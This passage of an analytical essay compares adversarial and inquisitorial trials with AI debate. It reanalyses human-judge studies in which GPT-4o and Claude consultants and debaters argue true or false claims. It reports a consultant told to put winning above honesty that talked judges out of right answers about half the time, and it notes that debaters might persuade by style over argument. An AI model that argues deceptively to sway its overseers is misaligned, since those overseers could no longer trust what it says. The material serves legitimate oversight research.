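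An earlier German experiment, published in 1977, suggests the opposite. Forty legal trainees and 40 students from outside law judged five fictional cases. Half of the participants received 20 selected items of information before the simulated proceedings. This preparation seemed to reduce distortions in how they evaluated the evidence, especially among the trainees.

Reading in advance could plausibly have either effect. It gives the judge an outline in which to place each piece of testimony, but it may also suggest a conclusion. Twenty selected items may have provided the outline without much of the conclusion, whereas an incriminating police file provides both. If so, a court might do well to keep the file but shorten it. Damaska noted that continental reformers already favoured this, hoping to tell the judge enough to ask sensible questions but too little to form a final opinion. An experimenter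 could test this explanation by giving some judges a short neutral summary, others a full file and others nothing before the same trial.

In *Perseverance in Courtroom Decisions*, Schunemann and Bandilla (1989) concluded instead that the best arrangement is an active judge who conducts the trial without knowing anything about the case beforehand, which is neither the German system nor the American one. They reviewed American and German simulations of two problems. One was perseverance, the tendency of evidence to keep influencing people after someone has discredited it, for example when cross-examination shows that an incriminating statement was wrong. The other was the effect of knowing the investigation file.

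The argument for keeping the file from the judge draws directly on the Mannheim results. It is less clear that the judge should run the trial, since neither problem involves comparing a judge who asks questions with one who listens. As Damaska warned, a judge without the file may also struggle to ask useful questions. The table shows the combinations.

| | Judge questions the witnesses | Judge only listens or reads |
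|---|---|---|
| Judge has seen the file | Continental trial | Mannheim participants with the file |
| Judge has not seen the file | Schunemann and Bandilla's proposal | 1972 experiment, Mannheim participants without the file, typical English or American trial |

Both versions of the 1972 experiment belong in the bottom right-hand cell. The Mannheim team compared conditions in different rows of the right-hand column. Damaska wanted experiments in the left-hand column, where the judge asks the questions.

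### Damaska's filmed crime

Damaska proposed an experiment that would do so. The researchers would script and film a staged crime, such as a killing by a drunken driver, and watch the film repeatedly until they had listed every fact a viewer could observe. Other people would watch the film and serve as the witnesses. The researchers could also plant a false witness to see how much damage a liar does under each procedure.

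Each trial would have a single judge. Beforehand, half of the judges would watch film clips meant to give them an expectation about what usually happens in such situations, much as the 1972 experimenters had read out earlier cases. The inquisitorial trials would follow the continental pattern. The judge could confront witnesses who contradicted each other and, if the questioning required it, would get brief summaries of what the witnesses had seen. In the adversarial trials, skilled lawyers would prepare their own witnesses and cross-examine the other side's while the judge listened. Afterwards, the judges would write down what they thought had happened, and the researchers would compare these accounts with the list.

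This design would address most of Damaska's objections to the 1972 experiment. The judges would have real uncertainty about the facts, and some would have to resolve it themselves. But the two kinds of trial would differ in several ways at once. If the questioning judges did worse, the summaries might have led them to form a theory too early, or they might have been bad at questioning. If they did better, it might be because no lawyer had rehearsed the witnesses. The experiment would show which kind of trial worked better under those conditions, but researchers would need further groups, such as questioning judges with no summaries, to find out why.

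Anderson and Hayden cited Damaska's critique five years later but mentioned no attempt to carry out the proposal. The Mannheim experiments used transcripts, so nobody could question the witnesses. Sheppard and Vidmar's studies of witness interviews came closer in one respect, since their witnesses had watched a filmed fight, but the studies did not vary whether a judge or a lawyer asked the questions in court.

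Cost is one obvious obstacle. Researchers can show one recorded trial to any number of silent judges, but a judge who asks questions needs live witnesses, and each judge will ask different questions. With twenty judges in each of Damaska's four groups, the researchers would have to stage forty inquisitorial trials, not counting the adversarial ones.

A Swiss experiment shows why researchers are tempted to use a recording instead. Kuhn, Enescu and colleagues (2008), in *Wird das Gerichtsurteil von der Reihenfolge der angehörten Zeugenaussagen beeinflusst?*, sent a film of a fictional hit-and-run trial, about twenty minutes long, to all 1,831 criminal judges in Switzerland. They arranged its three witnesses in all six possible orders. Of the 208 judges who replied, 83% acquitted. An eyewitness for the defence helped the defendant more when he appeared later. An alibi witness tended to help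 more when he appeared earlier, but that difference was not significant. The position of the prosecution's expert made no significant difference either. The researchers read this as a recency effect, which is generous because only one of the three witnesses showed it. The film let them reach far more professional judges than the Mannheim team had, but judges who normally question witnesses could not do so.

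Damaska also expected American researchers to have trouble recruiting judges who could question witnesses well, and continental researchers to have trouble recruiting lawyers who could cross-examine. A Croatian court had run into a similar problem in the 1960s, when the republic's chief justice came back from America impressed by cross-examination and had the parties examine witnesses in place of the judge. According to Damaska, the attempt was badly prepared and ended in a fiasco.

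## Whether countering bias makes verdicts more accurate

A judge who resists a bias can still reach the wrong verdict. Thibaut, Walker and Lind mentioned the common belief that biased judges tend to decide wrongly, and Damaska suspected from this that they also hoped to show something about accuracy. Their data could not show this because the tavern case had no independently correct verdict. The judges who resisted the planted expectation of guilt may have acquitted a guilty man.

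### Fewer false convictions, more errors

Damaska also distinguished protecting innocent defendants from reducing the total number of mistakes. A procedure that weakens an expectation of guilt should protect some innocent defendants, but it will probably also help some guilty ones, so the total can rise.

As an invented example, suppose that 70 of 100 defendants are guilty and that a court switches from one presenter to two.

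| | One presenter | Two presenters |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent defendants convicted | 12 | 6 |
| Guilty defendants acquitted | 7 | 21 |
| All errors | 19 | 27 |

The switch halves the false convictions, sparing six innocent people, but it also acquits 14 more guilty ones, so it adds eight errors overall. A court might still want it if it considers a false conviction more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false acquittal. The English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, would have accepted it easily. Damaska regarded how to weigh the two kinds of error as a question about values and left it out of the inquiry into truth-finding.

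The total number of errors also depends on how many defendants are guilty. If the error rates stay the same but only 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty, the change in procedure cuts false convictions from 28 to 14 and raises false acquittals from 3 to 9. The total falls from 31 to 23, so the change now makes the court more accurate.

### When a leaning is worth keeping

Some leanings are sound information. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of guilt after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if not. Suppose that 80% of people charged with a certain kind of assault are guilty, which makes the starting odds 4 to 1. If the evidence is perfectly balanced, the odds stay at 4 to 1. Someone who guesses "guilty" in every such case will be right 80% of the time, while someone who has shed the leaning and tosses a coin will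 be right half the time. (A criminal court should probably still acquit at 80%, because it tries much harder to avoid false convictions than false acquittals. The estimate is 80% all the same.)

Judges may use base rates too little. In *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of experiments, Engel (2022) reports that judges tend to overestimate the probability of a rare event when a clue points strongly to it. For example, if a test flags 90% of forged signatures and 5% of genuine ones, and one signature in a hundred is forged, a flagged signature has only about a 15% chance of being forged. A judge who puts the chance near 90% needs a stronger prior leaning towards the signature being genuine.

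A judge's initial leaning makes verdicts less accurate when it is false or comes from cases unlike the present one. The students in the 1972 experiment learned theirs from cases that nobody claimed were representative of real fights. Even a true base rate leads to error if the judge counts the evidence behind it twice. Suppose the police arrested a man because of an eyewitness, whose evidence alone moves the odds of guilt from even to 4 to 1. A judge who puts the odds at 4 to 1 because of the arrest, and then multiplies them by 4 again for the eyewitness, arrives at 16 to 1, a 94% probability of guilt, when the evidence supports 80%.

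The distortion that Carlson and Russo measured in jurors is a related mistake, because it gives a base rate more influence with each new fact, when the base rate should be counted only once.

Ideally, advocates would remove the double counting and the distortion but leave a sound base rate alone. The 1972 experiment can't show whether they did, because either weakening the distortion or discarding a sound base rate would have lowered the number of guilty verdicts.

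### How biased jurors can reach the right answer

In theory, a jury can reach the decision it would have made with full information even if it starts out biased and doesn't realize that each side is showing it only favourable evidence. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) showed this in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* for an idealized civil lawsuit, provided that both litigants choose to produce evidence.

Botelho's *Strategic behavior at trial* (2001) sets out their assumptions using their coin-flipping analogy. The truth about the defendant's liability is a number p, like the chance that a bent coin lands heads. Both litigants know p, but the jury doesn't. Each litigant can flip the coin as often as they like, at a constant cost per flip. Heads help the plaintiff and tails help the defendant, so the plaintiff reports only heads and the defendant only tails. The jury mistakes the combined reports for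 a random sample.

The jury's bias works like a stock of imaginary flips that it remembers from before the trial. If it starts with a imaginary heads and b imaginary tails, then sees H real heads and T real tails, its estimate of p is

(a + H) / (a + b + H + T).

The truth affects the verdict because the side it favours can produce evidence with less effort. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the plaintiff needs about 1.7 flips for every head, and the defendant needs 2.5 for every tail.

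A simplified version, which ignores luck in the flips, shows why this is enough. Let D be the money at stake and c the cost of a flip. Write A for all the heads, real and imaginary, B for all the tails, and S for the total. One more head raises the jury's estimate by about B/S², and one more tail lowers it by about A/S². Each side stops when another favourable result would cost as much as it brings in:

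D × B/S² = c/p for the plaintiff,

D × A/S² = c/(1 − p) for the defendant.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives A/B = p/(1 − p), so the jury's estimate, A/S, equals p and does not depend on the imaginary flips.

Suppose that p is 0.6 and the stake is 250 times the cost of a flip. The equations then give 36 heads and 24 tails, counting the imaginary ones. A neutral jury that starts with 10 imaginary heads and 10 imaginary tails will see 26 real heads and 14 real tails, and will estimate 36/60, or 0.6. A jury that starts with 20 imaginary heads and 5 imaginary tails leans heavily towards the plaintiff, with an initial estimate of 0.8. The plaintiff then does less work and produces only 16 heads, while the defendant does more and produces 19 tails, so the jury again estimates 0.6.

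A neutral investigator would do worse with this second jury. If the investigator flipped the coin 74 times, about as many as the two litigants do together, and reported every result, the jury would end up at about 0.65. The full sample would only dilute the jury's bias, whereas the litigants counter it, because the one it hurts has the most to gain from more evidence.

The verdict comes out right, but the defendant has to do more work to get it. Facing the biased jury, the defendant makes 47.5 flips on average instead of 35, while the plaintiff makes 27 instead of 43.

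### Where the correction fails

The condition that both sides produce evidence matters a great deal. The next table keeps the true value at 0.60 and varies first how firmly the jury holds its leaning and then how much the flips cost.

| Jury and litigants | Imaginary heads, tails | Real heads, tails | Jury's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral jury | 10, 10 | 26, 14 | 0.60 |
| Leaning towards the plaintiff | 20, 5 | 16, 19 | 0.60 |
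| Same leaning, held firmly | 48, 12 | 0, 9.3 | 0.69 |
| Same leaning, held very firmly | 80, 20 | 0, 0 | 0.80 |
| Neutral jury, plaintiff's flips at half price | 10, 10 | 46.3, 8.8 | 0.75 |

All three leaning juries start at 0.8 and differ only in how much evidence it takes to move them. A defendant facing the firm jury stops after about nine tails because another would cost more than it saved. A defendant facing the very firm jury presents none, so the verdict follows the jury's initial bias. The expectation planted in the 1972 experiment was probably closer to the second row than to the fourth, since the students had held it for only a short time.

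In the last row the jury has no bias, but cheaper evidence for one side moves the estimate from 0.60 to 0.75. Unequal stakes would also move it. In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains (2008) found that the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But each party's spending on investigation depends mainly on its wealth, which can lead to large inequalities. They concluded that the inquisitorial procedure may still be the better choice, because a state that runs the inquiry can control all the spending.

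Whether competition between the litigants corrects a bias also depends on the type of bias. Froeb and Kobayashi's jury acts as if it had already seen extra evidence, but it weighs the new evidence evenly. Botelho reports that Farmer and Pecorino (2000) instead made the bias multiply the evidence rather than add to it, and also varied how the jury responded to the amount of argument. Competition then failed to remove the bias, and under some conditions made it worse.

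In the coin example, a jury that counts every head as one and a half heads ends up at 0.69, even if the defendant gathers as much evidence as is worth paying for. It would reach the same figure from a neutral investigator's report, because it would treat 60 heads and 40 tails as 90 and 40. This is a problem for Fuller's argument, because he worried about a judge who gives less attention to the evidence against an early theory, which is much more like the multiplying kind of bias than the adding kind.

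Botelho relaxed other assumptions, allowing litigants to report unfavourable evidence and the court to choose whose evidence to rely on, including its own expert's. In that version, the court's prior beliefs did affect the outcome.

Advocates can introduce bias into a court that had none. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, considered trials in which everyone has the same evidence and each side offers an explanation of it. If the court could rank the explanations perfectly, both sides would have to offer the most likely one, because any exaggeration would lose. Exaggeration becomes worth the risk when the court sometimes misjudges explanations. If exaggerating makes one side lose more credibility than the other, decisions favour the side with the less likely and more extreme explanation. This bias shrinks as evidence accumulates or the court gets better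 at telling the explanations apart, so it should be worst when an inexpert judge has little evidence.

Adding advocates doesn't always bring out more information. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, showed that when revealing evidence takes money or effort, people with evidence may reveal less because they expect others to reveal more. Adding a source can then leave the decision-maker worse off.

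The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, and theorists disagree about which procedure is better. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* concluded that the adversarial procedure is strictly superior, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties. Kobayashi and Froeb's *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (2000) weighed the parties' better information against the neutrality of an idealized inquisitor and found that neither procedure dominated.

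### Experiments with a known answer

An experimenter can measure accuracy by building a dispute in which one side deserves to win. Block, Parker and colleagues did this with a referee and two parties in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2010, first published in 2000). They called the party who should win "Mr. Right" and the other "Mr. Wrong".

Guerra, Maraki and colleagues (2022), in *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems*, report that the parties in the adversarial trials controlled the development and presentation of the facts, while the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial trials, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties were only interested witnesses. The inquisitorial trials therefore had the active judge that Damaska had found missing in 1972.

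When only Mr. Wrong knew the information that discredited his case, the inquisitorial procedure revealed more of the hidden facts and led to more accurate decisions. But when Mr. Right had a clue to what Mr. Wrong was hiding, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

A likely reason is that when Mr. Right has a clue, he knows what to ask about and has every incentive to ask. Without one he has to guess, and a referee who can question both parties may be better placed to notice that something is missing. Real litigants often have clues about each other, particularly if they have done business together for years, as Adams and Zemp had, but a defendant charged over a stranger's death may have none.

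This is much better evidence about accuracy than the 1972 experiment, but Block and colleagues studied hidden information, not a judge's prior leaning. Damaska's filmed-crime experiment would have combined the two.

*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (Block and Parker, 2000) looks separately at cases where nobody reveals the decisive fact. Under Shin's theory, an adversarial referee should do well in these cases by inferring that a well-informed party who shows nothing probably has nothing good to show. The referees didn't reason this way. According to Guerra and colleagues, who cite the version published in 2004, inquisitorial referees were more accurate when the fact stayed hidden.

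Adversarial referees were also more inclined to divide the stake equally. Whether that counts as inaccurate depends partly on how error is measured. Suppose Mr. Right deserves all of a stake of 100. A referee who always awards everything to one party, and picks the right one 60% of the time, is off by 40 on average, while a referee who always splits the stake is off by 50. If the errors are squared to give large mistakes more weight, the splitter does better, averaging 2,500 against 4,000.

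The habit of splitting the difference suggests a less favourable explanation of the 1972 result. Hearing two opposed presenters may have made the biased judges feel that both sides had some merit, and so moved them towards the middle. That would have reduced the effect of the bias whether or not the defendant was guilty.

According to Guerra and colleagues, an experiment that Boudreau and McCubbins published in 2008 found that competition between two expert witnesses made them truthful and helped jurors decide, contrary to what critics of the adversarial system had expected. This is encouraging, but the forensic psychologists in Murrie's study scored the same offenders differently depending on who seemed to have hired them, which suggests that an expert can mislead a court without lying to it.

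In an experiment by Guerra and colleagues, careful defendants won more often under the inquisitorial system. We can learn little from this about whether judges find the truth, because no judge evaluated any evidence. The parties competed by spending money, and the one with the better case received a head start, which was larger in the inquisitorial version. In Guerra and colleagues' theory, the deserving party wins a purely adversarial trial half the time. The deserving party does much better in Froeb and Kobayashi's model because they assume that true evidence is cheaper to find. The hope behind AI debate, that lying is harder than exposing a lie, is a similar assumption.

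### Later tests of courtroom safeguards

Few studies have compared the two procedures directly. Engel's survey, which leaves out research on juries, cites only the 1972 study on whether adversarial procedure reduces a judge's bias. It also covers many experiments on whether courts get the facts right, and several of them cast doubt on relying on advocates to expose weak evidence. Cross-examination did little to guard against mistaken eyewitnesses. Both novices and experts were poor at detecting lies, and in one experiment judges responded much the same way to expert testimony whether or not it was valid and reliable.

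Cross-examination may even make a court's decisions worse. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi modelled a cross-examiner who tries to persuade the court that the opponent is withholding information, and found that allowing this without suitable safeguards lowered the quality of the court's decisions.

Some simpler measures look more promising. Engel reports an experiment by van Dijk, Sonnemans and colleagues in which panels made fewer errors than individual judges. Adding up the members' votes was enough to produce this improvement, and deliberation did not create new bias. If three judges each have an independent 70% chance of being right, a majority of them will be right 78% of the time. The advantage shrinks if all three share a leaning, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. In other experiments, the prospect of an appeal made decisions more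 accurate, and having to write out reasons before deciding reduced bias, whereas reasons written afterwards could just justify a biased decision.

When Wisconsin's courts use computer predictions of reoffending in sentencing, they must attach warnings about the predictions' limits. Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested such warnings and found that participants mostly ignored the standard ones. More vivid warnings, combined with payment, changed participants' decisions for the worse, because people followed the computer when it was wrong and their own first assessment had been right.

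## Human judges with prior beliefs in AI debates

Two recent studies recorded what people believed before they judged an AI debate, which makes them the closest successors to the 1972 experiment. In both, people who judged a debate reached the correct answer more often than people who heard a single AI consultant. Neither study used a neutral presenter, so they don't repeat the 1972 comparison.

### The judges and their beliefs

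Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false. From 650 people who filled in a survey, they chose 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. A judge first answered and gave a confidence rating, then either followed a debate between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o or talked to one copy acting as a consultant. Both formats lasted three rounds and let the judge ask questions, and afterwards the judge answered again.

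The consultant argued for the right answer about half the time. The researchers told it that winning was "the primary objective, not absolute honesty", and gave it web pages to cite, some of them misinformation. The judges had no access to the sources.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific topics that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Each participant first picked one of two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. The researchers called people who picked the true statement "grounded" judges and people who picked the false one "erroneous" judges. They aimed for roughly equal numbers of each and, where necessary, dropped some of the larger group at random.

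The participant then chose between two more specific statements. In the aircraft example, either the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or it funded some research and lost interest. After a debate or a consultancy, most participants answered the same question again. Copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made the arguments. Participants could question the consultant but could only read the debate, which had already finished. The study kept 507 people across five conditions, and each took part only once.

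In the aircraft debate, one AI brought up Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. The other AI had to argue that no such aircraft had ever worked reliably, because the researchers required each debater to keep to the general statement behind its claim. A consultant defending the same false claim could have left Concorde out, and nobody else would have mentioned it.

These beliefs differ from the expectation of guilt planted in 1972, which pushed every biased judge towards the same verdict. Sceptical views on COVID-19 did little to predict a judge's answers to particular claims. Before the debates, mainstream judges were right 64% of the time and sceptics 62%. For example, a sceptic might accept the claim that home-made cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks more readily than someone who trusts masks. The general beliefs that Carro and colleagues recorded were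 better predictors, since about 67% of first answers matched them.

### Accuracy before and after

The table gives the share of right answers before and after each procedure.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, all | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues, all | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
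| Grounded | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Erroneous | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate finished 10 points ahead of consultancy, a significant difference. The debate sessions also started slightly ahead, so the gap in improvement is nearer 8 points. Among sceptics, debate finished 4.7 points ahead and improved answers by only 2 points more than consultancy did. The text of the paper gives p = 0.2 for the sceptics' gap. (A figure caption in the same paper marks it as significant, but with about 220 sessions on each side, a gap of this size is well within the reach of chance.)

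Those 448 debate and 448 consultancy sessions came from only 68 people. Ten answers from one person provide less information than one answer each from ten people, because a careful judge will be careful every time. If all the sessions were independent, chance would produce the overall 10-point gap about 0.1% of the time. If two sessions with the same judge had a correlation of 0.2, which would be fairly high, the figure would be about 4%. The overall advantage is therefore probably real, but the comparisons within each group are less reliable.

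The selection of judges is a bigger worry. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were thus more diligent as a group and had several sessions of practice. Suppose the 17 others did a quarter of the consultancy sessions and were right in half of them. The remaining 51 would then have scored about 63% after consultancy, and debate's lead would shrink from 10 points to 7. Comparing the same 51 people in both phases would remove the selection problem, but not the effect of practice.

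Carro and colleagues avoided both difficulties by using each person once, but their groups differed substantially in accuracy from the start. Before reading anything, the 92 debate judges were right 41% of the time, which is below chance, and the 80 consultancy judges were right 51% of the time. Most of the difference came from the erroneous judges. In the debate condition, 9 of the 45 started with the right specific answer, compared with 12 of the 32 in the consultancy condition.

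A group that starts below 50% can improve by guessing again. This probably explains some, but not all, of the 16-point rise after debate. Nineteen judges moved from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. If those 23 had only guessed again, with right and wrong judges equally likely to do so, a split that favourable would occur only about 1% of the time. The rise was significant even after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The final accuracy of 57.6% is less impressive, since 92 people tossing coins would do at least as well about 9% of the time.

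Carro and colleagues report no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges, but their figures allow a rough one. The result depends on how one treats debate's lower starting point. Debate finished 9 points ahead, a gap that chance would produce about a quarter of the time. It also improved by 19 points more than consultancy, a difference that chance would produce about 3% of the time.

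Two other groups in the study read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it. Adding them gives 324 debate judges, who improved from 48.5% to 58.6%. These judges started much closer to the consultancy group, and their 10-point improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. They improved by about 13 points more than the consultancy group, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time, mainly because the consultancy group was so small. The study is good evidence that reading a debate improves people's answers, and weaker evidence that it improves them more than consultancy does.

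### Who changed their answers

A procedure should help a judge who starts with the wrong answer to change it and a judge who starts with the right answer to keep it. Rahman and colleagues report what happened when the consultant agreed or disagreed with the judge's first answer, using percentages that can be converted into numbers of sessions.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge changed answer |
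|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 62 (75%) |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 17 (19%) |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 71 (51%) |
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 14 (10%) |

Consultants who disagreed with the judge often changed the judge's mind. They succeeded more often when they argued for the truth, but a wrong consultant still talked the judge out of a right answer about half the time. Wrong consultants also had more opportunities, because most judges started out right. In total, consultancy moved judges to the truth 79 times and away from it 85 times.

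The debates can be broken down in the same way. The figures for Carro and colleagues include all 324 debate judges.

| Change of answer | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: wrong to right | 74 of 165 (45%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Rahman and colleagues: right to wrong | 43 of 283 (15%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Carro and colleagues: wrong to right | 58 of 167 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
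| Carro and colleagues: right to wrong | 25 of 157 (16%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

In both studies, debate's whole advantage over consultancy came from judges who started with the right answer and were less likely to abandon it. Debate did not correct wrong judges more often than consultancy did. This makes sense because someone in a debate always defends the right answer, whereas a judge whose consultant argues for the wrong answer has to defend the right one unaided.

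The COVID-19 judges changed their answers less often after a debate (26% of sessions) than after a consultancy (37%), contrary to Fuller's hope that advocates would keep a judge's mind open. But the changes they made after a debate were more often towards the truth (63%, compared with 48% after a consultancy).

The hardest test for debate is correcting judges who are confident in a wrong answer. Of the judges who started out wrong and at least 70% sure, debate corrected 33% and consultancy corrected 42%. The difference wasn't significant, but the results don't support the idea that debate is especially good at correcting confident mistakes.

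For AI training, the 45% and 35% in the table matter more than the comparison with consultancy. When the judge started out wrong, the honest debater lost more often than it won. These figures can fill in the simple model of AI debate used earlier. Let L be the share of debates in which judges follow their leaning, and h the honest debater's success rate in the rest. In the COVID-19 study,

L + (1 − L)h = 0.85 when the judge started out right,

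(1 − L)h = 0.45 when the judge started out wrong.

Subtracting gives L = 0.40, and therefore h = 0.75. The same calculation for Carro and colleagues implies that the leaning decides 49% of debates and the honest debater wins 69% of the others. Both are close to the 50% and 80% invented for the earlier example.

These estimates of L are probably too high. People tend to start out wrong on the trickier questions, where the honest debater may also have a harder case to make. Giving a first answer may also have committed some judges to it. On the other hand, nobody had trained these debaters to persuade human judges, and a trained debater might learn to do so by means other than argument. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which persuasive styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever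 side used them.

Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' study, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy, while accuracy slipped. After debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy also rose. Rahman and colleagues measured how well confidence matched accuracy using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.27 to 0.23, while consultancy worsened it from 0.27 to 0.34, so after consultancy the judges would have scored better by always answering 50%.

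### Whether prior beliefs mattered less after debate

If the 1972 interaction carried over to AI debate, a judge's general belief would affect the final answer less after a debate than after a consultancy.

In the COVID-19 study, the final accuracy of mainstream judges and sceptics differed by 8.4 points after consultancy and by 2.1 points after debate. The 1972 result would suggest this pattern, but the difference between the two gaps wasn't statistically significant (interaction p = 0.13). Rahman and colleagues emphasize that debate helped mainstream judges most. But separate results for each group don't establish that the groups differ, and the same problem affects Damaska's account of the 1972 verdicts.

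The direction of the gap is also odd, because mainstream judges were less accurate than sceptics after consultancy. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges gave it up in 46 of 76 sessions and sceptics in 25 of 64. Perhaps people who distrust official accounts of the pandemic also distrust a fluent AI with a list of sources. Debate narrowed the gap mostly by protecting mainstream judges from bad advice, and very little by correcting sceptics.

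The general beliefs in Carro and colleagues' study were plainly true or false, which makes the comparison cleaner. Among all 324 debate judges, grounded judges scored 26 points higher on final answers than erroneous ones, and after consultancy the gap was 24 points. A false general belief therefore hurt final answers about equally under either procedure.

The different starting points also complicate this. The gap was 37 points before the debates and 23 before the consultancies, and only debate narrowed it. With only 80 consultancy judges, the 2-point difference between the final gaps has a margin of error of about 24 points, so there could be a large interaction in either direction. The researchers had planned the number of participants to detect this interaction, assuming a medium-sized effect, but they report the results separately for each group.

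Debate clearly helped judges with mistaken beliefs. Their accuracy rose from 28% to 44% across the three groups, though they were still wrong more often than right. The beliefs were also weak and about unfamiliar subjects, with average confidence in the first answers under 60 out of 100.

### Voting and discussion

If one judge's leaning is a problem, several judges might correct each other. Carro and colleagues tried this in two ways.

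First, they sorted judges who had already read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes. The majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best final result for human judges in the study. Both increases were significant.

The rise of 19 points looks larger than the individual judges' rise, but voting exaggerates changes of this kind. If each judge has an independent chance p of being right, a majority of three is right with probability

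3p² − 2p³.

Majority voting moves accuracy further from 50%, whether individual accuracy is above or below it. The voters' answer changes imply that individual accuracy rose by 13 points. If it rose from 45.4% to 58.4%, the formula gives majority-vote accuracies of 43.1% and 62.5%, which match the observed figures. The result shows no sign that voting had any effect beyond what the formula predicts.

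Confidence weighting added little. After the debate, it gave the right answer for 47 of 72 groups, compared with 45 for simple voting, and it had also been two groups ahead before the debate. The votes came from people whose individual answers the study had already counted, so the voting result does not independently confirm that debate works.

Majority voting didn't remove a shared leaning either. After the debate, the majority was right 83% of the time in groups where most judges had started with the true general belief, but only 42% of the time, or 44% with confidence weighting, where most had started with the false one. An AI developer who recruited three judges from the same background could easily end up with a group that mostly started with the false belief.

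In the other approach, 127 people discussed the debate in small chat rooms with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy had risen from 52% to 63% after they read the debate, and it was 62% after the discussion. Their confidence still rose, from 66 to 71. Another 105 people deliberated with two language models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy went from 54% to 57%, a change that could easily be due to chance. People may have had little to tell each other, since everyone in a room had read the same debate and few knew anything else about the subject.

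### The missing neutral presenter

In the 1972 experiment, the single presenter gave both sides' facts, while an AI consultant argues for only one side. Comparing debate with consultancy therefore doesn't separate the effect of hearing the opposing case from the effect of hearing it from a rival.

| | One speaker | Two rival speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge hears one side | AI consultancy | |
| Judge hears both sides | Neutral presenter of 1972 | Advocates of 1972, AI debate |

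The 1972 experiment compared the two cells in the bottom row. The AI studies compared AI debate with the cell at the top left. To connect them, let N be the accuracy that the COVID-19 judges would have reached with one neutral AI that set out both cases. Debate's lead then splits into two parts:

70.1 − 60.0 = (70.1 − N) + (N − 60.0).

The first part is the value of having rivals, the subject of the 1972 experiment, and the second is the value of hearing both sides. Rivalry would account for about 2 of the 10 points if N were 68%, and about 8 if N were 62%.

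The judges' changes of answer suggest that much of debate's lead over consultancy comes from hearing both sides. Most of the harm from consultancy occurred when the consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, and nobody presented the other side. A neutral AI would have presented it. This is an inference, though, and a neutral AI might present the true case less forcefully than an advocate would.

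No study appears to have tested all three arrangements with human judges. The closest is *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), in which 80 people checked claims that others had drawn from Wikipedia and worded to mislead. Some participants read one explanation from GPT-3.5, a much older model, of whether the claim was true. Others read two of its explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. Unlike a consultant, the model giving a single explanation gave its best guess, which was right for 78% of the claims.

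When that guess was wrong, people who saw only the single explanation were right 35% of the time, compared with 56% for people who saw both sides. When the guess was right, the figures were 87% and 73%. Both differences were significant. Hearing both sides from one source therefore protected people from a misleading explanation, but it also reduced the benefit of a good one.

A consultant is right only half the time. If the single explanations had also been right only half the time, average accuracy would have been about 61% with one side and 64% or 65% with both. This advantage is much smaller than debate's 10 points in the COVID-19 study. The difference is only weak evidence that rivalry matters, because the claims and models were also different and each condition had only 16 people. The reweighting also assumes that the claims the model got wrong were no harder than the rest.

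The two explanations could not reply to each other, either. For one false claim, that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, the supporting explanation repeated the wrong ranking and the opposing one gave the correct ranking, fifth. Readers had to decide which to believe, whereas a debater could have challenged its opponent for evidence. Sometimes the model failed to argue its assigned side and both explanations reached the same conclusion. This gave readers a useful clue that a determined debater would not provide.

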